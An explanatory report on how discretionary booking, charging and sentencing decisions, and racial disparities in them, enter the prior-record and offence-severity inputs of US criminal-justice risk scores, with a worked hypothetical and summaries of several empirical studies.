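# Racial disparities in charging and sentencing as inputs to risk scores in the US justice system

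## How a criminal case becomes input to a risk score

Courts, probation departments and prisons in the United States use risk tools, which are scoring rules or statistical models that estimate how likely a person is to be arrested again, miss a court date or break prison rules. Most tools draw heavily on official records of the person's arrests, convictions and sentences. Some early tools counted race as a factor, according to the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice* (2024), but modern ones do not. Scores can still differ by race, because police, prosecutors and judges use discretion in the decisions that create those records, and they may not use it evenly.

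If two people did the same thing but officials recorded it differently, how much of that difference would end up in their risk scores? A hypothetical case helps show where it can enter.

### The shove and the phone

Hale is thirty and has no criminal record. He shoves a stranger at a bus stop, takes the phone out of the man's hand and runs, but police catch him. The stranger is not injured. Whether Hale has committed theft or robbery depends on the shove.

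Under the common law, the judge-made rules from which American states took many of their definitions of crimes, an unlawful taking was plain theft (larceny) unless the thief used violence, but even slight force counted as violence. According to the Supreme Court's review of the old authorities in *Stokeling v. United States* (2019), enough force to overcome the victim's resistance made the taking a robbery, "however slight" that resistance was. Breaking a watch chain or pushing someone about to distract them was enough. Florida and Minnesota still draw the line there, and the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, has noted that merely snatching property is not robbery in either state. In Hale's case, the question is whether the stranger held on and the shove broke his grip, or the two men collided as Hale ran off, and an honest witness might describe it either way.

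The line between robbery and theft also varies by state. In *Stokeling*, the government counted 43 states that in 1986 required only enough force to overcome resistance, five that required force causing bodily injury, and two, along with the District of Columbia, that accepted less force, such as purse snatching. Stokeling's lawyers put the first group at 31 at most, and the Court saw no need to settle the number. On either count, what Hale did could be robbery in one state and theft in another.

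Even within one state, the law does not always settle whether a purse snatching is robbery. The California Court of Appeal (2005) found no California decision holding that a purse snatching can never be robbery, and said that it depends on the facts. In a later case, prosecutors charged one man's purse snatchings over three months as a mixture of robbery and grand theft from a person. The California Court of Appeal (2014) conditionally reversed one of his robbery convictions because the trial judge had not told the jurors about the lesser offence of grand theft.

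### What each official decides and leaves on file

Legislatures cannot foresee the circumstances of every crime, so they let officials use their own judgement within limits set by law. *The Justice System*, an overview by the Bureau of Justice Statistics, calls this use of judgement "discretion" and lists who has it at each stage. Each state and the federal government runs its own system, so the limits vary.

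Police make the first decisions in a case when they choose which laws to enforce, whom to search and whom to arrest. An arrest requires only probable cause, a reasonable basis for believing that the person committed an offence. When officers bring Hale to the jail, they enter a booking charge, and a prosecutor may not have looked at the evidence yet. An officer who believes the stranger's account of a struggle can enter robbery, while another officer might enter theft after hearing the same account. The jail's file now holds an arrest date and a booking charge.

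Hale must then go before a judge or magistrate without unnecessary delay. The judge tells him the charges, considers whether there is probable cause to hold him, and may decide whether to release him before trial and on what conditions. If the court uses a pretrial risk tool, it does so at this hearing. The court records the release decision in its file and later notes any hearing he misses.

The prosecutor has more options than the officer. According to the New York City Mayor's Office of Criminal Justice's *Anatomy of the criminal justice system*, prosecutors assess whether the evidence is strong enough to file charges. Hale's prosecutor can charge him with robbery, charge him with theft or file nothing, in which case the jail must release him. She can also reduce or drop the charge later. A preliminary hearing or a grand jury may check for probable cause, but neither will ordinarily push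 her to choose the milder of two charges that the evidence supports. In some places, a defendant with no record, like Hale, may be eligible for diversion, in which the prosecutor drops the case after he completes, for example, a treatment programme. Either the filed charge or a dismissal remains on file.

Many cases end in a guilty plea, sometimes after bargaining over the charge. If Hale pleads guilty to theft, the judge may accept or reject the plea. If he goes to trial, the jury may convict him of robbery or the lesser offence, or acquit him. An accepted plea or a guilty verdict determines the conviction charge and its grade, either misdemeanour or felony, the more serious class of crime. In this example, one version of Hale pleads guilty to misdemeanour theft and the other to felony robbery.

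In most cases, the judge decides the sentence. Some statutes allow a broad range of sentences, and others require prison for certain offences, so the choice of charge may already have determined part of the sentence. Probation officers often write a report on the defendant before sentencing. Suppose the judge gives the first Hale probation, which lets him stay free under conditions, and the second eight months in jail. The file now records the type and length of each sentence.

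Together these entries make up Hale's prior record. It lists an offence, a grade, a date and a sentence, but usually not how hard he shoved.

Denard Stokeling's case shows how much the name of an old offence can affect a later sentence. After a 2015 arrest, he pleaded guilty to having a gun as a convicted felon. Federal law sets a 15-year minimum for that crime if the person has three earlier convictions for violent felonies, and the dispute was over whether his 1997 Florida robbery conviction counted. He had grabbed a woman by the neck and tried to remove her necklaces while she held on to them. The trial judge thought that this did not justify the longer term and gave him less than half the minimum. The appeals court reversed, holding that the judge should have applied the legal definition of the crime instead of making a fresh finding about how violent that particular robbery was. The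 Supreme Court agreed, by five votes to four, that Florida robbery met the federal test. The federal statute is not a risk tool, and a judge applying it at least hears argument about what the old conviction means, whereas a clerk filling in a score sheet normally works from the offence named on file.

### From the file to a recommendation

A risk tool has four parts. The inputs are facts about the person, often coded as yes or no. Some tools use more than 100 of them and others fewer than ten, the Department of Justice reports. Each input carries a weight, the number of points it is worth. The score is the total:

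score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

where each *x* is an input and each *w* its weight. The simplest tools weight every input equally. Others take their weights from regression, a statistical method for estimating how strongly each input goes with an outcome, and some recent ones use machine learning, which need not produce a simple sum. The last part is a table that sorts scores into bands such as low, moderate and high, and may attach a recommendation to each band. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* describes one such table, the Release Conditions Matrix, which each locality develops for itself.

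Developers set statistical weights by training the model on records of people whose later history they know. The Appeal's *Risk Assessment* gives the example of a spreadsheet with one row per person, columns for age and number of earlier arrests, and a final column showing whether police arrested the person again within two years. That column is the outcome label, the recorded event the tool is built to predict. As The Appeal points out, nearly any model of reoffending uses arrests both as a predictor and as the outcome it predicts.

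Officials use risk scores in three main settings. Before trial, a score informs the decision to release or detain. After conviction, it can inform the sentence and how closely officers supervise people on probation or parole. In prison, it helps staff decide on the type of facility, the housing unit and access to programmes. Pennsylvania's prisons, for example, use a scored tool to set custody levels. Most tools used for prison classification were designed to estimate reoffending after release rather than misconduct in prison. Scores are generally advisory in all three settings, but *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (Warren, Ballard and Anderson, 2026) classes individual risk tools as high-risk because even advisory scores often shape what officials do.

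### Three ways for severity to enter

An offence-severity variable is any input that grades how serious a current or past offence is. Felony flags, violent-offence flags and numerical gravity scores qualify, but age and a simple count of missed court dates do not. The variable comes in three forms, which are based on different decisions and different amounts of proof.

Before trial, the current charge is an accusation, and its severity depends on what the officer or prosecutor has alleged so far. The Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial tool, defines an offence as violent if the person causes or attempts to cause physical injury through force or violence, but staff apply that definition by looking up the charge on a local list. The California list published by CPOC, the association of the state's chief probation officers, includes robbery. Yet the Supreme Court stressed in *Stokeling* that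 the struggle in a robbery "need not cause pain or injury". A shove that caused no injury can therefore count as violent if the officer books it as robbery.

Past convictions have stronger support because a court has accepted a plea or a jury has returned a verdict. But plea bargaining can affect which offence is recorded. The recorded offence may be less serious than what happened, or it may be a charge that a frightened defendant accepted to end the case.

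Of the three kinds of input, past sentences are the least direct measure of what a person did. A jail term partly reflects the offence, but also the judge, the sentencing law at the time and the person's existing record. The Arizona Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) includes all three kinds, with separate factors for a current violent offence, earlier convictions and an earlier sentence to incarceration.

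One event can pass through all three. For example, a hypothetical tool with four inputs recommends plain release for a score of 0 or 1, supervised release for 2 or 3, and a detention hearing for 4 or more. It scores Hale first on the night of the phone incident and again five years later, when police arrest him for shoplifting.

| Input | Points | First arrest, booked as theft | First arrest, booked as robbery | Second arrest, after theft conviction | Second arrest, after robbery conviction |
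|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current charge is violent | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Past felony conviction | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Past violent conviction | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Past sentence to jail or prison | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Score** | | **0** | **2** | **0** | **4** |

Both versions of Hale shoved the same stranger and later shoplifted the same goods. The gap between their scores is two points at the first arrest and four at the second, because a single robbery conviction counts toward three separate inputs. In general, the gap is the sum of each input's weight multiplied by the difference in what officials recorded for that input, so other weights would give other gaps.

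### A gap and its possible causes

Race has played no part so far in the difference between Hale's two records. *Justice Reinvestment in Vermont Results of Racial Equity in Sentencing Analysis* (Bastomski, Dardeau and Sackey, 2022) defines a racial disparity as any situation in which racial groups experience unequal treatment or outcomes, and adds that finding evidence of a disparity is different from understanding what causes it. Discrimination is narrower and means that officials treat similar cases differently because of race. A disparity may come from discrimination, from differences in what people did, or from neither.

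In a hypothetical county, police arrest equal numbers of Black and white people for taking phones from strangers. They book 40 per cent of the Black arrestees for robbery and 25 per cent of the white ones, a disparity of 15 percentage points. The Black arrestees may have used force more often, in which case the disparity reflects a difference in conduct. Or the facts may have been alike and officers more readily saw a struggle when the suspect was Black, which is discrimination.

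Or perhaps the county has two police districts. Officers book half of all phone takings as robbery in the first and a fifth in the second, regardless of the arrestee's race. If two thirds of the Black arrestees and one sixth of the white ones come from the first district, the county's figures are 40 per cent for Black arrestees and 25 per cent for white ones. Even if the conduct is identical throughout the county, some people in the first district face a robbery charge that they would have avoided in the second, and Black arrestees are more likely to be among them.

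Telling these explanations apart requires evidence of what happened that does not depend on the charge. Such evidence can be hard to get because police often write the account as well as choose the charge. The distinction also matters for what it means to treat people consistently. The Department of Justice says one benefit of risk tools is that developers can design them to give similar estimates to people with a similar "crime charged and criminal history". By that standard, the two Hales are no longer similar once they are booked, and a tool that scores them differently is working as intended.

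An inherited disparity is a racial gap in risk scores that comes from earlier official decisions, when the tool itself does not use race. Its size depends on how unevenly officials record similar conduct and how many points the tool assigns to what they record. Either factor can be close to zero. Later officials can also correct earlier decisions. For example, a prosecutor who reduces a doubtful robbery charge to theft keeps the robbery out of the conviction record, though perhaps too late to change the pretrial score that helped decide whether Hale was released that week.

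## How booking and charging decide the recorded severity of an offence

Hale's two records came from a single choice between theft and robbery. Officials in real cases have more choices, because criminal codes overlap and one event can fit several offences. They also decide how many counts to list, whether to allege a gun, and what drug weight to record. Several research teams have studied whether these choices differ for Black and white suspects who did the same thing. Nobody records conduct directly, so each team has used a proxy for it, and their results disagree partly because the proxies vary in quality.

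### The choices that set severity

How much the booking charge matters depends on how often prosecutors change it. Shima Baradaran Baughman and colleagues sampled 414 case files from 2019, containing 1,340 charges, in one unnamed mid-sized county. For each charge, they compared the offence that police recommended with the one that the prosecutor filed. According to *Charging "Handoffs" Between Police and Prosecutors* (2026), a blog summary of their paper, police and prosecutors generally chose charges of similar severity, except for weapon offences. These are averages by offence type, so individual charges may have moved up or down, but they give no sign that prosecutors routinely reduce the charges that police recommend.

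Prosecutors can also add counts. In a nineteenth-century example from Clark's *Stacking the Charges* (2026), a street sweeper skipped a day's work and the prosecutor chose how many unswept streets to charge him for. Charge stacking, the filing of several charges over one incident, gives a prosecutor charges to trade for a guilty plea and a fallback if the jury acquits on the main one. Over 95 per cent of convictions in the United States come from pleas, and Bowman and colleagues, in *An Integrated Model of Prosecutor Decision Making*, describe the charge and the number of counts as the anchor for the negotiation.

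Some charges carry a mandatory minimum, a prison term below which the judge ordinarily cannot go. Rehavi and Starr (2014), in *Racial Disparity in Federal Criminal Sentences*, describe a burglary in which police find a gun in the car the burglar arrived in. The prosecutor may allege that the burglary was a crime of violence, that the gun met the legal definition of a firearm, and that the burglar carried it during and in relation to the crime. If all three hold, federal law adds five years to the burglary sentence. A lenient prosecutor can instead "swallow the gun" and charge only the burglary.

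In federal drug cases, the minimum sentence depends on the recorded weight of drugs, which can differ from the amount police found on the defendant. A prosecutor can rely on an informant's account of earlier sales. In a conspiracy, the court can attribute everything the group sold to each member.

Later charge reductions are uncommon in the federal system. Rehavi and Starr found that the lead charge was the same at the start and end of about 85 per cent of their cases. In North Carolina, reductions have been an important way to avoid mandatory prison terms, and the racial pattern in those reductions has changed over time.

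### Mandatory minimums in federal court

Most earlier research on federal sentencing compared Black and white defendants with similar convictions. That comparison misses any disparity that arose before conviction. If prosecutors had charged the Black defendants more harshly for the same conduct, the more serious convictions would make their longer sentences look justified.

Rehavi and Starr therefore started from the arrest. They linked records from the US Marshals Service, federal prosecutors, the courts and the Sentencing Commission, which writes the federal sentencing guidelines. They followed 36,659 men, all US citizens, whose cases reached federal prosecutors between fiscal years 2006 and 2008 and involved violent, property, weapons or regulatory offences. They used the arrest offence, which the Marshals record using more than 400 codes, as a stand-in for conduct.

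Black men in the sample received prison sentences averaging 65 months and white men 38 months, counting those who were not imprisoned as zero. Among men with the same kind of arrest offence, the gap at the median sentence was 34 per cent. Controlling for criminal history reduced it to 13 per cent, and adding age, education and federal district reduced it to about 9 per cent. District accounted for most of that last reduction, since Black arrestees were concentrated in districts where sentences are more severe for everyone. Most of the original gap was therefore associated with the arrest offence and the prior record, both of which the law allows a judge to consider.

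Much of the remaining disparity was associated with mandatory minimums. Prosecutors filed charges carrying a mandatory minimum against 7.5 per cent of white arrestees and 16.4 per cent of Black arrestees. For Black arrestees comparable to the average white arrestee, the estimate was 12.4 per cent. The study's headline figure expresses the difference between 7.5 and 12.4 per cent as odds 1.75 times as high (0.142 compared with 0.081). About five more Black arrestees in every hundred faced such a charge than their arrest offences and records would predict.

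When Rehavi and Starr added mandatory-minimum charges to their model, the 9 per cent sentence gap fell to about 4 per cent. Their coding of the initial charges was cautious and missed many minimums. When they instead used the Sentencing Commission's more accurate record of which convictions carried a mandatory minimum, the gap was 3 per cent, too small to distinguish from zero.

The disparity was in the length of sentences. Black arrestees were no more likely to go to prison than comparable white arrestees, and prosecutors were very slightly less likely to charge them at all. A risk tool that records only whether someone has ever served time would not reflect this gap, but one that grades the length of past sentences could. A tool with a violent-offence flag could also reflect it if the added gun charge triggered the flag.

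Rehavi and Starr tested whether the gap arose because Black arrestees had committed worse versions of the same offences. For arrests before fiscal year 2008, they had written descriptions drawn from the arresting officers' notes, which they checked for guns, other weapons, drugs, conspiracy, and victims who were children or police officers. Accounting for these details did not change the gap, which was about 6 per cent in this smaller group. The gap also did not shrink when they accounted for whether the defendant had a court-appointed lawyer, a good sign of poverty. Criminal histories were missing for about a tenth of the sample, but even the most extreme assumptions about them gave a gap between 5 and 11 per cent.

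The arrest offence is harder to check, because an officer chose it. If officers overstate what Black suspects did, a Black man did less than a white man with the same arrest offence, and the true gap is larger than the estimate. If officers understate it, prosecutors who appear harsh may only be charging Black suspects for what they did. Rehavi and Starr think overstatement is more likely, given research on state and local police, but concede that federal agents may differ.

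Controlling for criminal history raises a similar problem. It treats the prior record as accurate, so any earlier disparities in how officials built that record count as an explanation of the gap rather than part of it.

*Partisan Prosecutions* finds a similar disparity in state courts. In its data on 39 million charges from Texas, Virginia and Washington, the charges against Black defendants would carry prison terms 11 to 14 per cent longer on average. The gap remains after controlling for district, prior record and arrest charge, but this study also has to use the arrest charge as a proxy for conduct.

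### The 280-gram threshold

Tuttle (2025), in *Racial Disparities in Federal Sentencing*, studied federal drug sentencing, which depends less on what the arresting officer wrote. Until August 2010, 50 grams of crack cocaine or 5,000 grams of powder cocaine triggered a ten-year federal minimum sentence. The Fair Sentencing Act raised the crack threshold to 280 grams.

Fifty is a round number, and cases may cluster there for innocent reasons. Before the Act, 280 grams had no such pull, and hardly any case fell there. If cases began to pile up at 280 grams once it triggered ten years, someone was probably responding to the law. Tuttle measured the pile-up by a method called difference-in-bunching:

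1. Take the crack weights recorded at federal sentencing before the change, in 41,253 cases, and find the share from 280 grams up to 290. It was about 0.5 per cent.
2. Find the same share in the 9,020 cases sentenced under the new threshold, from 2011 to 2015. It was 3.3 percentage points higher.
3. Assume that the share would have stayed the same without the new threshold. The rise then measures how many cases ended up at the line because of it.
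4. Repeat the comparison by race. The rise was 1.35 points for white defendants and 3.44 points for Black and Hispanic defendants.

Only 544 of the later defendants were white, and these figures imply that about nine of them were in the 280-gram range. To test whether so small a number could be due to chance, Tuttle ran 500 trials that randomly assigned white defendants to that range at the rates for Black and Hispanic defendants. Only six trials produced a gap as large as the real one.

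Most of the cases in the pile-up at 280 grams had probably moved up from smaller amounts. The pile-up alone does not show that prosecutors were being harsh, because someone caught with 400 grams might have bargained the figure down to 280. But if such bargaining explained the pile-up, the share of cases above 290 grams should have fallen, and it rose slightly. The share between 50 and 280 grams fell by enough to account for about 80 per cent of the pile-up, though the margin of error runs from under half to more than all of it. The pile-up was also larger in cases that went to trial, where a plea bargain could not have produced it.

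There is unusually good evidence that the Black and Hispanic defendants dealt in amounts similar to those of white defendants. Before the Act, prosecutors had much less to gain from adding weight to a case already above 50 grams, so the recorded amounts between 60 and 280 grams from that period are a fair guide to what people had sold. Their distribution was nearly identical for white defendants and for Black and Hispanic defendants. Drug seizure records and a survey of federal prisoners also show similar amounts by race. This evidence concerns groups and cannot establish what any one defendant did.

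To find out who was raising the recorded drug weights, Tuttle looked for the pile-up at each stage of a case. It did not appear in drug seizures, so police are an unlikely source. The share of large cases in Florida's state courts did not change, so those courts were apparently not passing large cases to federal court. Surveys showed no sign that Black and Hispanic people had begun using or selling more drugs. But the pile-up appears in federal prosecutors' case files.

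Only about 30 per cent of prosecutors with at least ten drug cases after 2010 had an unusual share of those cases at 280 grams, and a stricter statistical test flagged 22 per cent. Prosecutors whose cases had clustered at the old threshold tended to have clusters at the new ones too, and the pattern continued when they moved to another district. The prosecutors' files do not give the defendant's race, so Tuttle estimated it from the racial mix of people sentenced in each district each month. The evidence that this minority of prosecutors produced the racial gap is therefore less direct than the evidence for the gap itself.

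Until June 2013, a judge could find the drug weight on a balance of probabilities. The Supreme Court then held in *Alleyne v. United States* that any fact that raises a minimum sentence must be proved to a jury beyond a reasonable doubt. The share of cases at 280 to 290 grams in the prosecutors' files fell from 9.1 per cent in 2011 to 2013 to 6.8 per cent in 2014 to 2016, which suggests that some of the earlier weights would not have convinced a jury. Another change may also have contributed to the drop. In August 2013 the Attorney General told prosecutors not to charge threshold weights against certain non-violent defendants with short records, although about two thirds of the defendants at the threshold had records too long for this instruction to cover them. When Tuttle looked only at the 60 days on either side of the ruling, the drop was too imprecise to be sure of.

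Tuttle also tested other explanations for the racial gap. The gap persisted among defendants of similar age and education, and among those with and without a weapon or a conspiracy charge. It was clearest among people with short or moderate criminal records, and could not be distinguished from chance among people with the longest records. In the years with data, White, Black and Hispanic crack defendants hired private lawyers at almost the same rate, about 22 per cent. The clustering was associated more with particular prosecutors than with particular judges.

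The pile-up of Black and Hispanic defendants was greater in states where people more often searched Google for a racial slur. Tuttle takes this as suggestive evidence that prosecutors were prejudiced, rather than using race to guess at drug sales they could not see. Statewide searches are only an indirect measure of any one prosecutor's views. Whatever the motive, the same drug weight goes on the defendant's record.

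The effect was large for the people concerned. Defendants just above the threshold received 11.4 years on average, compared with 9.6 years for those just below it. But few people were affected, and the Act as a whole cut the average crack sentence by about 1.3 years, mostly to the benefit of Black defendants. Tuttle estimates that the clustering accounts for at most 6 per cent of the racial gap in crack sentences.

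### Extra charges in Cook County

Most prosecutions take place in state courts, where charging data are rarer. The State's Attorney for Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, published records of felony cases from 2011 to 2024, and Clark used them to study charge stacking. Black and Hispanic defendants faced just over three felony charges on average, compared with just under two and a half for white defendants. Depending on which other factors Clark accounted for, such as the offence and the arresting agency, Black defendants faced between 0.36 and 0.68 more charges than white defendants.

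Defendants could face more charges because their conduct justified more. Clark therefore used an outcome test, which looks at how often the charges led to conviction. If prosecutors require equally strong evidence for all defendants before adding a charge, the added charges should lead to conviction about equally often for each group. If they add charges against Black defendants on weaker evidence, a smaller share of those charges should lead to conviction.

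Courts convicted 95.5 per cent of white defendants and 93.2 per cent of Black defendants on the primary, or lead, charge in the case. On additional charges, they convicted 78.4 per cent of white defendants and 68.2 per cent of Black defendants. Clark then matched charges that shared, among other things, the original offence, the judge, the city and the month of arrest. The difference on primary charges disappeared, but Black defendants were still 3 percentage points less likely to be convicted on additional charges.

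The Cook County data leave out criminal history, which could affect both the charges and the bargaining. To account for it roughly, Clark looked only at people whom judges had released without bail, who were less likely to have long records, and found a gap of 6 points. The gap was also 6 points among matched charges that went to trial, so the result does not depend on which charges prosecutors dropped in plea deals.

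A known weakness of outcome tests is that the average added charge can be weaker in one group even if prosecutors apply the same minimum standard to everyone, because that group may have more cases that barely meet it. Clark got similar results from a second statistical method that tries to estimate the standard itself, but it needs further assumptions. Clark also says the data cannot separate racial hostility from career incentives to pursue some defendants harder.

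In the study's data, prosecutors charged only Black defendants under 761 provisions of the criminal code and only white defendants under 396. This difference does not by itself show uneven charging, because the data contain more than four times as many Black arrestees as white ones, and rarely used provisions will turn up more often in the larger group even if prosecutors apply them evenly.

Stacking may have little effect on a risk score that uses only the lead charge, since Clark found no sign that lead charges against Black defendants were weaker. It is more likely to affect a score that counts pending charges or flags a case if any charge in it is violent. Some of the racial difference in extra charges also remains in the conviction record. Clark's raw counts work out to about 42 additional convictions for every 100 primary charges against Black defendants and 30 for every 100 against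 white defendants, even though Black defendants avoided conviction on more of the extra charges. These totals are not adjusted for differences between the cases.

The test also cannot detect when prosecutors chose the harsher of two provable charges, though it can detect charges that were too weak to prove. Hale's robbery charge, for example, might have held up in court. Prosecutors could have chosen robbery more often for Black defendants than for white defendants who had done the same thing, and conviction rates on the lead charge could still be equal.

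### What prosecutors inherit from police

*Examining Racial Disparities in Criminal Case Outcomes among Indigent Defendants*, by Owens, Kerrison and Da Silveira, found that the main disparity in San Francisco was already present before prosecutors had made any decision. The study followed 10,753 public defender cases from 2011 to 2014, from booking to outcome. It measured severity with the California Attorney General's ranking of offences, which accounts for the number of charges and the seriousness of each.

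The table gives the difference between Black and white defendants, before and after adjustment. The adjusted booking figures compare people of similar age, sex, criminal history and neighbourhood. The adjusted figures for prosecutors' decisions also account for the booking charges.

| Measure | Raw difference | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|
| Felonies at booking | +24% | +22% |
| Total severity at booking | +48% | +46% |
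| Felonies added by prosecutors | +26% | −7% (not significant) |
| Severity added by prosecutors | +21% | −13% (not significant) |
| Felonies reduced to misdemeanours | −25% | −6% (not significant) |

Police booked Black defendants on charges nearly 50 per cent more severe than those of similar white defendants. Prosecutors then added more felonies to the Black defendants' cases, but about as many as they would have added for anyone with the same booking charges and criminal record. Plea bargaining neither widened nor closed the gap. Black defendants averaged 0.30 felony convictions each, and white defendants 0.19. Owens and colleagues attribute 46 per cent of that difference to booking charges and about a third to criminal history.

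Police booked Latino defendants for fewer felonies and more misdemeanours than white defendants, and the total severity of the two groups' bookings was about the same after adjustment.

These results do not establish that the police were biased or that the prosecutors were fair. The adjustments account for who the defendants were and where they lived, but not for what they did. Owens and colleagues acknowledge that actual criminal conduct could explain some or all of the booking gap. Treating people with the same booking charges equally is fair only if those charges were right. If police had overstated what Black suspects did, even-handed prosecutors would have passed the error on. The study also excludes everyone who could afford a lawyer.

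A pretrial tool that scores people soon after booking takes in this gap before a prosecutor has had much chance to correct it.

In Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, the causes are even harder to separate. Anwar and Engberg (2025), in *Charging, Pretrial Detention, and Case Disposition Decisions*, a study for the research organisation RAND, examined why the county locks up a disproportionate number of Black people. They found disparities at every stage, but differences in how often people were charged contributed most. Black residents were also more likely to be charged with "low-discretion" crimes, which victims or witnesses are very likely to report whatever the police do. This suggests that some of the gap reflects differences in offending. The county had no data on how each incident came to police attention, so Anwar and Engberg could not tell how much of the gap this explained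 or whether policing added to it.

Later decisions in Harris County also drew on recorded severity. Anwar and Engberg list the seriousness of current charges and recorded criminal history among the reasons Black defendants spent longer in jail before trial. They also list slower cases and a lower likelihood of paying bail.

### Prosecutors who show no gap or narrow it

All these studies have to assume that the cases they compare are alike, but an experiment can ensure it. For *Race and Class* (2019), Robertson, Baughman and Wright gave 467 working prosecutors from around the country descriptions of the same case that differed only in what they revealed about the defendant's race and social class. One version left out both, as a pilot of race-blind charging. The prosecutors decided whether to charge a felony, whether to seek a fine or imprisonment, and how much of either to seek. Robertson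 and colleagues found no detectable effect of race or class on any of these decisions and concluded that known disparities must have other causes.

Random assignment rules out the possibility that the Black defendants' cases were really more serious, which is a problem for the other studies. If most prosecutors were strongly biased when reading case files, an experiment like this should have had a good chance of showing it.

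The study could have missed a smaller bias. If the prosecutors were split evenly among the five versions, two with a Black defendant and two with a white one, and about half chose a felony, the margin of error on the racial difference would be around 10 percentage points either way. Rehavi and Starr found a 5-point gap in mandatory-minimum charges. Tuttle's results suggest that bias is confined to a minority of prosecutors, and an average over all prosecutors would dilute it. Prosecutors may also take more care over a hypothetical case in a study than over a real one when their workload is heavy.

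In North Carolina, the racial disparity in charge reductions reversed between 1995 and 2019. State law makes prison mandatory for some defendants once their criminal history passes a cut-off, but a prosecutor can avoid this by reducing the charge. Harrington and Shaffer (2025), in *Brokers of Bias in the Criminal System*, used these cut-offs to study whose charges prosecutors reduced. Black defendants were at first less likely than white defendants to get a reduction that avoided mandatory prison, but were more likely to get one by the end of the period.

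The change came from the kinds of arrest that police typically initiate themselves, rather than those that begin with a report from the public. Officers have the most discretion in such arrests, so prosecutors may have been correcting for what they saw as uneven policing, or they may have become more lenient about those offences for other reasons. In either case, a reduction lowers the conviction charge on the defendant's record but leaves the original arrest charge in place. Two risk tools could therefore score the same case differently if one counts arrests and the other counts convictions.

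Individual prosecutors in the state also differ widely. North Carolina offices assign cases to their prosecutors more or less at random, so differences in prosecutors' results over many cases are likely to come from the prosecutors themselves. Harrington and Shaffer (2026), in *Gatekeepers of Disparities*, estimated how much each prosecutor widened or narrowed the racial gap in incarceration. A prosecutor whose effect on the gap was one standard deviation below average reduced it by 1.3 percentage points, about 40 per cent of the raw difference. If the estimates follow a bell curve, roughly one in six prosecutors reduced the gap by at least that much. A prosecutor equally far above average would widen it by 1.3 points. Black prosecutors and Democrats narrowed the gap on average, but most of the variation was among prosecutors of the same race or party.

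### Severity at equal conduct

Tuttle's analysis of crack weights and the experiment by Robertson and colleagues come closest to comparing equal conduct. Tuttle found more severe records for Black and Hispanic defendants, while Robertson and colleagues found no difference in prosecutors' choices. The two results are compatible if a minority of prosecutors is responsible for most of the disparity. The North Carolina evidence is consistent with this explanation, since some prosecutors there widened the gap and others narrowed it.

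The other studies of prosecutors start from the police account of the case and do not test whether it was accurate. They can show what prosecutors added to that account. These additions seem to have fallen more heavily on Black defendants in federal court and Cook County, but they did not in San Francisco. The cause of the 46 per cent difference in severity at booking in San Francisco is especially uncertain, because the study had no separate measure of what the defendants did. To determine the cause, researchers would need records of thousands of incidents that did not come from the arresting officers, such as emergency calls or video.

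There is good evidence that some prosecutors have recorded the same conduct as more serious when the defendant was Black or Hispanic. The best-measured differences affect a few defendants in every hundred. The evidence does not support applying one figure to the whole country, or even assuming that the disparity always runs in the same direction.

Small differences of this kind affect risk scores unevenly. Suppose that a tool adds two points for a violent charge and that, for the same conduct, prosecutors file one against five more of every hundred Black defendants than of every hundred white defendants. The average scores of the two groups differ by only a tenth of a point, but those five people each score two points higher. In Hale's hypothetical tool, two points were enough to change plain release to supervised release.

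## How sentences and convictions build up in the prior record

A booking charge can raise a person's risk score the same day, while a conviction and its sentence can raise every score that person receives for years. Risk tools may therefore count the same difference in treatment again at each new arrest.

### Racial gaps in federal sentences

The most recent national figures come from the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2023), which examined federal sentences from fiscal years 2017 to 2021. After adjusting for other differences between the groups, the Commission found that Black men received sentences 13.4 per cent longer than white men, and Hispanic men 11.2 per cent longer.

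Most of the gap came from the choice between prison and probation. Black men were 23.4 per cent less likely than white men to receive probation, and Hispanic men were 26.6 per cent less likely. Courts imprisoned 94 per cent of the people in the study, so these differences amount to perhaps one or two people in every hundred. Among men sent to prison, Black men received terms 4.7 per cent longer than white men, and Hispanic men received terms 1.9 per cent longer.

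That smaller gap was concentrated in short sentences. For terms of up to 18 months, Black men received 6.8 per cent more time than white men, or about 25 extra days on a one-year term. Their terms were 1.3 per cent longer between 18 months and five years, and about 1 per cent shorter above five years. Hispanic women's sentences were 27.8 per cent longer than white women's overall, but among women sent to prison, Hispanic women's terms were 5.9 per cent shorter. Prison terms for Black and white women did not differ significantly.

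The racial gap in probation would affect scores from a tool that records whether someone has ever served time. If a tool instead groups past sentences by length, the gap in prison terms would have little effect, because 25 days rarely moves a sentence into a different group.

In its news release, the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2023) says it controlled for "available personal and offense characteristics" of more than 300,000 people. According to Gilna in *U.S. Sentencing Commission Report*, the Commission's previous report controlled for factors including criminal history, age, education and citizenship, and put the sentencing gap between Black and white men at 19.1 per cent for 2012 to 2016. The newer report put the gap at 13.4 per cent, but this may not be a real decline because the Commission changed its methods between the two reports. A study for the Bureau of Justice Statistics estimated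 that Black men's prison sentences were 5 to 10 per cent longer than white men's for similar crimes from 2005 to 2012.

The Commission's chair, Judge Carlton Reeves, said the Commission had limited insight into the causes because it had no data on decisions by police and prosecutors.

### What a control for severity removes

The federal sentencing guidelines recommend a range of sentences based on the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's criminal history. Researchers have typically compared people with the same recommended sentence and treated any remaining racial gap as the disparity. Starr and Rehavi (2013), in *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity*, object that the recommendation is itself the result of charging, plea bargaining and the court's findings of fact. Holding it constant therefore leaves any disparity from those earlier decisions out of the estimate. The US Sentencing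 Commission's 2010 study also controlled for whether the judge had departed from the recommended range, which left out any disparity in that decision too.

Suppose that 100 Black and 100 white defendants did the same thing. Prosecutors file the more serious of two possible charges against 50 of the Black defendants and 40 of the white ones. Judges then give 60 months for the serious charge and 24 for the lesser one, whatever the defendant's race. The average sentence is 42 months for Black defendants and 38.4 for white defendants, a gap of 9 per cent, but a study that compares people with the same charge would find no gap. If judges took three months off every Black defendant's sentence, the study would find leniency towards Black defendants, even though their average of 39 months would still be longer than the white average.

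In their work on mandatory minimums, Starr and Rehavi measured the racial gap in sentences starting from the arrest and found that it was about 10 per cent, or about 14 per cent with drug cases included.

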